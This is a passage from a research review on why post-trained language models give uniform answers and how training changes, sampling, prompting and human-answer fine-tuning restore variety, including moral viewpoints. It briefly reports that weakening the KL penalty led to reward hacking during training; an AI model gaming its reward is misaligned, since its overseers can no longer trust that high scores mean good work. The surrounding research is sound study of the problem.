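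Sinha and colleagues target the feedback loop directly with inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In their simplified model, the logit for outcome i changes at the rate p_i·a_i, where a_i is the outcome's reward minus the average reward. Scaling changes this rate to r_i − p_i·S, where S is the sum of all the rewards, so the logit stops changing when p_i = r_i/S. The division must use a fixed copy of the probability at each update, because otherwise the average of r/p would equal S whatever the model did. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end at 53% and 47%, compared with 88% and 12% under the standard objective at a β of 0.05. But a mediocre outcome with a reward of 0.5 would also keep half the probability of an outcome with a reward of 1. With this scaling, a KL penalty can still keep the model near the reference model, but it isn't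 needed to prevent collapse.

A cruder change is to weaken or remove the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reports that this helps models cover more solutions in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but often makes training unstable, with reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

### Preferring rare good answers in the training pairs

Another kind of test keeps the objective but changes the training data. Showing annotators a wider set of contrasting answers makes it possible for a model to learn a minority's preference. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes which of a model's sampled answers become training pairs.

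The standard method scores a pool of answers with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) first forms two groups from the scored pool. With a setting of 30%, the upper group contains answers that score within the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the lower group contains those within the bottom 30%. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20, the upper group starts at 0.17 and the lower group ends at 0.13. DivPO then pairs the most unusual answer in the upper group, as the preferred answer, with the most ordinary answer in the lower group, as the rejected one, and trains on the pair with the normal DPO loss. Unusual can mean improbable under the model, made of rare words, or different from the rest according to an AI judge.

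The first test used a single request for an invented person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B gave more than one in ten people the name Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people from each trained model and divided the number of distinct values by the number of correctly formatted outputs.

| Model | Distinct values per valid output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
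| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24% | 46% |
| DPO on recorded samples | 20% | 99% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 9% | 100% |
| DivPO on recorded samples (word frequency) | 45% | 99% |
| DivPO on fresh samples (word frequency) | 54% | 100% |

The measure understates the diversity of models with more valid outputs, because new values become rarer as a sample grows. DPO on recorded samples produced more distinct values than the original model by raw count. DPO on fresh samples did reduce diversity, from about 1,100 distinct values per attribute to about 850, even though it had twice as many valid outputs.

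Every valid person earned the same reward, so the objective gave the model no reason to favor the name Astrid. Diversity fell sharply only when the model kept learning from its own latest samples, which is consistent with a feedback loop. DivPO reversed the drop in diversity with the same loss function and β at 0.1, so a small β need not make a model's answers uniform if the preference pairs favor rare ones. DivPO may even have added too much variety, since more than 5,000 different first names among 10,000 people is probably more than any real population has.

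In the second test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With the 30% setting, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and the reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words. The advantage shrank when Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model expand the lists into paragraphs. Stories from DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than stories from DPO's, and nobody measured whether their plots differed more.

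### Paying for variety along with quality

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds diversity to the reward. Its method, Darling, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to decide whether each pair of answers means the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Darling multiplies this by the quality score, so a bad answer earns little for being different. Suppose two of four equally funny jokes make the same pun, and the other two are different from each other. Each joke with the shared pun differs from two of the other three, so it earns two-thirds as much as each of the remaining jokes.

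Two Llama models were trained on 10,000 prompts from real users. Each cell below gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, followed by the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.28; 32% | 2.95; 45% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08; 49% | 2.31; 73% |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely answers | 3.53; 46% | 3.15; 70% |
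| DivPO | 4.34; 44% | not tested |
| Darling | 5.49; 55% | 4.26; 80% |

Training for quality alone removed 60% of the smaller model's distinct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss with the same algorithm on another small model, so the amount by which reinforcement learning narrows a chat model's answers depends on the setup. Darling kept the smaller model's variety and increased the larger one's, and both models gave better answers than under quality-only training. Li and colleagues credit the wider exploration that Darling's diversity reward encourages. If they are right, some of the narrowing under ordinary training came from settling too early on a good answer and was not necessary for quality.

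The size of the gain on NoveltyBench is less certain. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the benchmark's own classifier, so Darling optimized something very close to the benchmark's own measure. Ratings on a separate creative writing test also improved, from 636 to 905 for the smaller model, but an AI judged the writing. One of their examples shows a side effect. A user asks for a single online shop that sells leather wallets, without the whole thought process. The original 70B model names Amazon all four times. The Darling model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and each time adds a long justification the user had said they didn't need.

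Darling shows that a model can optimize a learned reward heavily without its diversity collapsing, as long as part of the reward is for diversity. It does not isolate a cause of collapse, because it would raise diversity in a model narrowed by any of the suspected causes.

### Removing bias from the preferences

Typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar text, needs its own removal test, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers could estimate the strength of the bias, α, from human ratings, then train two otherwise identical models, one with the original reward and one with α log π_ref(y) subtracted from it. If the corrected model's outputs were more varied and no worse in quality, that would be strong evidence that typicality bias is a main cause of diversity collapse.

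DivPO comes close to removing typicality bias when it uses the model's own probabilities to decide which answers are unusual. It then favors improbable answers, the reverse of that bias. This corresponds to a negative α in the formula for the sharpened distribution, which makes the exponent γ = 1 + α/β smaller than 1 and flattens the distribution. But adding an opposite bias would make a model's answers more diverse even if annotators had never favored typical text.

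*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses counterfactual data augmentation to remove other biases, adding altered examples that target a particular bias. The biases it lists from earlier work include length, sycophancy and a preference for familiar knowledge, but not a preference for probable text. Applying the method to that preference would require pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in predictability. Some of Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories no longer worked when they made them less predictable, which suggests that such pairs would be hard to write.

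*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to preserve variety in image generators, rather than language models, by correcting the reward signal. It applies a fixed correction to suppress scores inflated by the reward model's biases. The paper argues that the generator then stops converging on patterns that merely score well with the reward model and explores a wider range of images.

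### Fine-tuning on what people answered

If narrow demonstrations cause the collapse, broad ones should reverse it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) by training models on answers from many people and comparing the variety of the models' answers with that of the people's answers.

Their measure, the collision ratio, is based on the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same. If residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets, that probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model's answers split 80/15/5, it is 0.665. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the residents', here 1.75. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means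 it is too varied.

Limited data can push the ratio either way. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and models trained on different small samples learn 60/40 or 40/60. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5, so random error alone makes them look slightly collapsed. A starting model that spreads its probability too widely can have the opposite effect. Both errors must shrink as the model learns the human distribution, because the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from that distribution to the model. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

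The surveys were the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a multiple-choice question. Before training, three of the four models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of a ratio of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

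The clear cases of excess variety came from programming. The same four models wrote 32 programs for each of more than 2,600 problems, and the researchers compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. Programs from the two Qwen models were more varied than the human solutions, while those from the two Gemma models were less varied. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four models moved closer to 1.

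These models had already been instruction-tuned, so a few thousand human answers were enough to undo their excess uniformity on survey questions. Imitation therefore does not always narrow a model, which supports the view that narrow demonstrations are the cause when it does. However, a survey answer is a choice from a short list, and nobody has shown that this training makes an assistant's essays as varied as people's or that its effect survives later preference optimization. Matching the amount of variety is also easier than matching its content. A model that reversed the residents' shares to 20/30/50 would still have a perfect collision ratio of 1, so work on moral views tries to match the distribution of stances itself.

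### What each test leaves open

| Suspected cause | Intervention | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on entropy | SPL (Slocum and colleagues) | Better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature; quality falls at high settings | An entropy bonus would widen any narrowed model |
| Reference model's bias | Conditional preference matching (Xiao and colleagues) | Closer match to the reward model's preferences | No test of variety in meaning |
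| Unequal rewards and starting odds among good answers | MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Both numbers survive in the 1-or-2 test; modest gain in chat | Embedding distance did not recover; also counters the feedback loop |
| Training pairs that ignore rarity | DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Far more varied names and keywords | Small gain in full stories; possible overshoot |
| Reward for quality alone | Darling (Li and colleagues) | Variety kept or increased, with better answers | Classifier shares its labels with the benchmark |
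| Biased reward model | Corrected reward signal | Reported gain in variety for images | No equivalent test on text |
| Narrow fine-tuning data | Training on human answers (Skobelev and colleagues) | Survey variety within 10% of the human level | Short answers; no later preference optimization |
| Typicality bias | No published removal test found | None | Its share of the collapse is unknown |

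## Whether sampling and prompting restore variety

Retraining a model requires access to its weights and enough money. People without these can still change the sampling method or the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that such changes cannot repair diversity collapse on their own, while Zhang and colleagues report that a different prompt recovered two-thirds of a base model's variety. The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right.

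### Temperature and the samplers built around it

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before taking the exponential, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If one token's logit is higher than another's by g, that token is e^(g/T) times as likely to be sampled.

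Raising the temperature does little to restore variety when the gap between the top two logits is large. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to choose among a few options with stated probabilities. The gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats (natural-log units). At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At 2, the highest temperature the model's interface allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17. Raising the temperature does help when the collapse is mild. With a gap of 3.75 nats, a temperature of 2 lowers the odds from 43 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

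Other samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. All three only remove options, so on their own they reduce variety. They can increase it only by making a higher temperature tolerable.

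### Why heat damages fluency first

Suppose that at some point in a story the model assigns a probability of 90% to one token, 1% to each of nine good alternatives, and the remaining 1% to 10,000 unsuitable tokens combined.

| Temperature | Favorite | Nine good alternatives | 10,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

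The good alternatives never get more than about 19% of the probability at any temperature. Most of the probability lost by the top token goes to the unsuitable tokens, because there are so many of them and a higher temperature raises the least likely tokens by the largest factor. A single unsuitable token can ruin a sentence, and the model then has to continue from it. But a different plot usually takes several unlikely choices that fit together. This would explain why Janus could not restore variety to text-davinci-002 by raising the temperature.

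In this example, a cutoff after the tenth token would solve the problem. At temperature 2, the good alternatives would then get 49%, with no nonsense. Real distributions are messier. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested candidate tokens one by one. They forced the model to use each token, let it finish the text with its most likely choices, and had an AI judge decide whether the result was valid. On a story task, they followed Qwen3.5-35B's ranking down to the 80,000th token and found good and bad tokens mixed through most of it. A strict cutoff therefore loses many good continuations, and a loose one lets in bad tokens. Larger models separated good tokens from bad only slightly better.

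The losses multiply as a text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 branching points, only 12% of the good texts remain reachable. With 50 branching points, 0.5% remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for every method that ranks tokens by probability and cuts the ranking somewhere, even if the cutoff adapts to the context. The proof assumes that the conflict between good and bad tokens recurs at many positions. They measured this conflict over at most three successive tokens, and it got worse with each one.

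Sampling can also cause errors at positions where only one token is correct. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a word problem in which Llama 3.1 8B had to write the price of some cleats. The most likely token, 20, led to the correct total of 115, while sampling 30 led to 105. On their mathematics tests, the standard samplers all had about the same tradeoff between accuracy and diversity. They improved on it by training a small classifier to recognize positions where sampling is risky, then taking the most likely token there and sampling freely elsewhere. But the classifier learns from problems with checkable answers, which stories don't have.

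"Artificial Hivemind" tested min-p sampling, found that outputs remained uniform, and called for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that min-p was a poor choice for the test, since a reanalysis of the human ratings from its inventors' own study found no gain in diversity over ordinary samplers.

### Asking for several answers at once

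Prompting avoids the token-by-token problem because the model can stay at a temperature where its text is fluent. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. A user or program can then draw one.

The theory starts from a completely collapsed model, which always gives its most likely reply. A request for one joke gets the same joke every time, while a request for five gets the same list of five jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plain list gives its items equal weight, whereas a list with probabilities can approximate how often such items occurred in the pretraining text. The argument holds whatever caused the collapse, so the method's success is not evidence for typicality bias.

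In a test of the probabilities that models state, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over the 50 US states. Averaged over ten trials, its KL divergence from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset, was only 0.12. Direct requests for a state mostly returned a few names, such as California and Texas.

For creative writing, verbalized sampling was tested on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt collected in lists of five. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in embedding distance as those from direct prompting. When the model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", three directly prompted stories all began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's home. The stories from verbalized sampling were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in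 the middle of a song.

Verbalized sampling helped more capable models more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models. Variants that added step-by-step thinking or several rounds of requests could improve quality. Users can also adjust diversity by asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold, and lower thresholds gave more diverse answers. Verbalized sampling kept its advantage across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, so it can be combined with temperature adjustment.

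The figure of two-thirds comes from Tulu 3 70B, whose training stages are all public. On the poem task, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%, where 100% would mean entirely unrelated poems. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout post-training. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

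Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently tested verbalized sampling in *PRISM*, while developing their own training method (unrelated to the PRISM dataset). Their results show that small models can also gain a good deal. On story prompts, verbalized sampling raised diversity from 30 to 42 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 30 to 41 for Llama 3.1 8B. Quality scores also rose, from 36 to 42 and from 36 to 40 respectively.

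Xu and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the embeddings of special tokens in the prompt. In models trained without this noise, adding it at inference raised diversity but lowered quality by 3 to 6 points out of 100. Models trained with the noise, on several good answers per prompt, did much better. On the story prompts, the trained Qwen model was about as diverse as the original model with verbalized sampling, but its quality score was higher, at 51 compared with 42.

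### Whether the probabilities matter

A simpler prompt asks only for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different the two answers in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. For stories it achieved almost none.

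Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no general advantage in asking for probabilities. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. They collected 50 answers to each of NoveltyBench's curated prompts. Asking the model to list every answer it could think of scored 10.0% with Llama 3.1 8B and 11.0% with GPT-4o. Also asking for probabilities lowered the scores to 9.2% and 8.7%. A version of Zhang and colleagues' wording scored 9.1% and 7.3%, and removing the part about probabilities hardly changed those scores. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities slightly helped Llama but hurt GPT-4o.

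These results conflict less than they seem to. The answers in Liu and colleagues' lists were mostly short, like jokes, and for jokes the human ratings also show little benefit from probabilities. The disagreement is mainly about longer writing, for which only Zhang and colleagues have human ratings. Zhang and colleagues also had two models write 1,000 competition math problems with each kind of prompt, trained small models on the problems, and tested them on three benchmarks. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems written one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

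Asking for any kind of list increases variety but lowers quality. On requests from real users, Liu and colleagues compared 50 answers written one at a time with 50 taken from lists. For a model picked at random from 18 open ones, the number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 to 27.8 with lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. On the curated prompts, listed answers were also about a third as long. Quality tended to decline further down the list, so a user who needs only one good answer may get a better result by requesting a single answer.

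### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues studied why asking for a list succeeds where repeated requests fail, using tasks simple enough to have a known right answer. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always gave A. When they swapped the percentages, it always gave B, so it was using the percentages, but only to pick the more likely option.

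The collapse was weaker in requests with more options. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when asked for a random letter, it answered G in 47%. When the prompt forbade 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Asking for a list works similarly, because the model has the earlier items in its context and normally avoids repeating them, so it moves on to its next choice.

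The researchers tried eight ways of requesting one draw at a time, including a step-by-step sampling algorithm. All eight had an average error of at least 0.43, measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The algorithm failed because it needs a random number, which the model also had to supply. Asking in a single call for a list of draws, or for the probabilities themselves, cut the error to 0.03.

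That last number is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts stated the target and the model only had to reproduce it. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys without giving the results. The usual method prompts the model many times, each time to answer as a different person described by age, party and other traits. Its average error was 0.46, and in 57% of the cases that Jang and colleagues repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time. Asking once for the whole population's distribution reduced the error to 0.22. The model could therefore report a spread of answers that separate calls did not produce, although it still misplaced more than a fifth of the probability.

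Post-training makes models worse at drawing from a target distribution. In three model families, the average error was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. In OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the final stage. The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on both five-option targets with unequal probabilities.

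The model can supply the probabilities, and a random number generator can draw an answer from them. For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the wording of the question between calls, which reduced the error on the Pew questions by 21%.

### Independent answers or items on one list

Karouzos and colleagues sampled separate answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The only change they made at inference in the trained models was to suppress written reasoning. They compared temperatures only for the base model, where switching from the recommended settings to their own lowered embedding distance by 11%, and they didn't test list prompts. Their experiments therefore don't support a general conclusion about inference-time methods, though the evidence on temperature from other studies points the same way.

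Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, pooled 30 answers from lists of five. If a collapsed model returned the same five unrelated jokes whenever it was asked for a list, six calls would give 30 answers. These form 435 pairs, 360 of which would contain two different jokes. The average distance would be 83% of the maximum, even though every call after the first added nothing new. The same model would score zero if asked for one joke at a time. A high pooled score, including the 66.8% for Tulu, therefore doesn't separate variety within lists from variety between them.

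Liu and colleagues' counts for recent models give a rough answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed about seven answers per call, and 50 collected answers contained 24 to 27 distinct ones. Identical lists would have given about seven, and lists with no overlap 50. So the lists do change from call to call, but about half of what they contain is repetition. (These are averages over many requests, some of which allow far more answers than others.)

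Schaeffer and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they changed the prompt but still collected one reply per call. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, using a plain request and five rewordings. In one rewording, they asked for an original metaphor without clichés. In another, they told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. In the strongest, they cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, the effective rank of each model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings spread.

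The ideas changed less than the embeddings. An AI model sorted the metaphors by their core idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Between 39% and 45% of answers were impossible to classify, compared with 20% before, and the researchers did not establish whether the answers stayed as good. Rewording reliably makes separate answers more diverse by embedding measures and makes the most common idea less dominant, but there is no good evidence yet that it adds many new ideas.

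Having a model list several candidate replies and then picking one can also make outcomes vary more across separate conversations. Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model playing the potential donor proposed several replies and the software picked one. The final donations were closer to the human distribution than with direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model fine-tuned on real dialogues. Each dialogue produced only one donation, so the variety cannot come from counting several items in one list.

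The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for decoding but poorly for prompting. Post-training seems to leave many of the alternatives available but make them rare in reply to a plain request. People who don't know to ask differently will still get the usual answer, unless the company running the assistant requests a list behind the scenes and draws from it. That would take extra computation and probably reduce quality somewhat. Researchers could measure how much variety such a system restores by drawing one item from each of many lists and comparing the results with the same number of single answers from the base model. None of these studies reports that comparison.

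## Whether moral variety is lost and can be recovered

Most of the evidence that prompting restores variety comes from jokes, stories and metaphors. Moral views need a stricter test because, while a joke can be good even if no person would have thought of it, a range of moral views is of little use unless people hold them and the model presents them fairly.

### The gap between people and models

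Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the moral judgments of language models with those of users of r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell posts in neutral terms and dropped every retelling that it could still trace to the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgments each. Each judgment had a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a reason. The researchers then asked ten language models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given.

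Models matched human verdicts well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The reasons differed too. The researchers used a classifier to identify the values mentioned in each reason, then grouped them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values appear on both top-ten lists, so the models drew largely on values that people also mention often, but relied much more on a few of them. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

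The gap is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 0 means only one value appears and 1 means all appear equally often, models averaged 0.46 and people 0.57. This suggests that models also reuse the same values across dilemmas, while people's reasons change more with the situation.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. They used 14 pairs that earlier researchers had shown to people, in which the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025.

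In another version, respondents could choose to flip a coin. People used this option across nearly all the pairs, but models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Some models also followed rigid rules. In a separate set of comparisons, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People usually did too, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

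These results don't show that post-training caused the gap, because both studies tested finished assistants and had no base models to compare them with. The same few values may already dominate the pretraining text, and asking for a concise explanation may encourage stock reasons. It is also unclear how much one model should vary over 32 runs when the human answers come from 32 different people.

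### Comparisons before and after training

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) was an early attempt to isolate the effect of preference optimization. It compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, now several generations old. In each pair, one model had been through preference optimization and the other generally had not. Each model simulated many different people, who named the color they associated with a word or judged which animals and politicians were most alike. The preference-optimized models were generally less diverse, though Gemma was an exception in some settings, and no model was as diverse as people on the color task.

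This comparison provides little evidence about moral views, since neither task involves them. It also provides little evidence about base models, because the only one in the study, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results. The remaining comparisons mostly show how preference optimization affects models that were already fine-tuned.

The embedding distance among Olmo 3's answers about values fell steeply. This is more direct evidence on whether moral variety is lost, but the answers could have become more alike in wording, stance or moral reasons.

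In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the models' internal activations instead. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over scenarios about it and subtracted the average over other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's activation space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with a concern lay further along its direction than other posts did.

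All five concerns passed this test in all seven base models, although some of the differences were small. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models showed no common pattern. The care signal became stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, the sanctity signal became stronger in Mistral 7B, all five signals became weaker in Qwen2.5 7B, and those in Llama 3.1 70B barely changed. The directions also affect behavior, because pushing a model's activations along them shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in nearly every case.

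The ability to distinguish moral concerns therefore appears before post-training and survives it, at least in these models. That makes recovery plausible, but the assistants may not draw on all five concerns when they answer. A model could represent loyalty and sanctity well and still argue from autonomy every time. Yu and colleagues measured representations but not how often each concern appears in ordinary answers.

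### Training a model towards one side

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about causes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested them at intervals. They measured steerability and the default stance, which is the view a model expresses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, based on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from tolerance of uncertainty to a preference for structure. A question about uncertainty, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Few of the questions are moral dilemmas in a strict sense, but people answer them differently because they value different things.

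The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The training questions were all multiple-choice. The test questions were new to the models, and more than half were about work or family, two topics that never appeared in training.

A question counted as steerable only if the model answered correctly both when told to take one side and when told to take the other, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. Its last column covers a further experiment, in which the researchers taught the collapsed models to recognize which answer expresses which view.

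| Llama 3.1 | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default stance in its own words (4 is neutral, 7 is the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Follows instructions in its own words (7 is fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

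After SFT, Llama picked the trained side on nearly every multiple-choice question, even when the prompt asked for the other side. The results for work and family were almost the same as for familiar topics, so the model had learned to favor a general value rather than particular answers. Its default also shifted in free-form answers, although it was trained only on multiple-choice questions.

Steerability held up much better in free writing than in multiple choice. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, the final models scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but still above the neutral score of 4. They could often argue for a view they would not choose from two options. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of this ability until late in training. The multiple-choice results therefore overstate how much steerability a user would lose when asking for an essay.

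With DPO, a model's default can shift without much loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β (here the KL weight, which is the inverse of Dierking and colleagues' β). Steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 but fell below 25% with β at 0.05. A team could therefore give a model a firm default and keep it steerable, but would have to hold it closer to the reference model.

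The RLHF results are harder to interpret. With a weaker KL penalty, the multiple-choice default moved further towards the trained side, from 52% at a β of 0.2 to 92% at 0.001, and steerability fell faster. In free writing, though, the models trained with a stronger penalty generally ended up less steerable. This may be because the KL penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it did nothing to stop the model from drifting towards other text. At a β of 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and nearly a third of their free-text answers were malformed. Some of the measured loss of steerability probably comes from general damage to the model.

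The SFT result is better supported. In six of the twelve Llama runs, the final model still put at least 80% of its probability on the answer letters, and steerability in those runs was also below 1%.

Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect of disagreement in the preference data. They reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions and fitted new reward models. These still scored the majority's side higher on most unseen questions, and RLHF at the smallest β moved the default as far as unanimous preferences had. With 45% reversed, the trained side was the more likely answer on 70% of questions.

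This looks like the magnified majority that the theory predicts, but the measure can't show it directly because it records only which answer is more likely, not how much more likely. A model that gave the majority's answer exactly 75% of the time on every question would score 100%, even if it represented the minority perfectly.

### Loss of knowledge or habit?

A model might fail to take the opposing side because it can't identify which answer expresses that side, or because it can identify the answer but gives the other one. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described a view to the model and asked only which of the two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test.

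They interpret recognition failures as a sign that the model "can't" follow the instruction, but habit seems at least as likely an explanation. SFT trained the model to pick, say, the individualist answer every time it saw such a pair. If that habit were strong enough, the model would pick the same answer whatever the question was, and would fail the recognition test without having forgotten anything. The free-text results support this reading, since the same models could still argue for the opposing side to some extent.

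The recovery also suggests that the collapse is a habit. Starting from the collapsed Llama models, the researchers trained only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. Such quick recovery would be surprising if training had erased the model's knowledge of the other view. Some of the gain may have carried over from one task to the other because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. But free writing improved too, and its average score for following instructions ended above its starting level.

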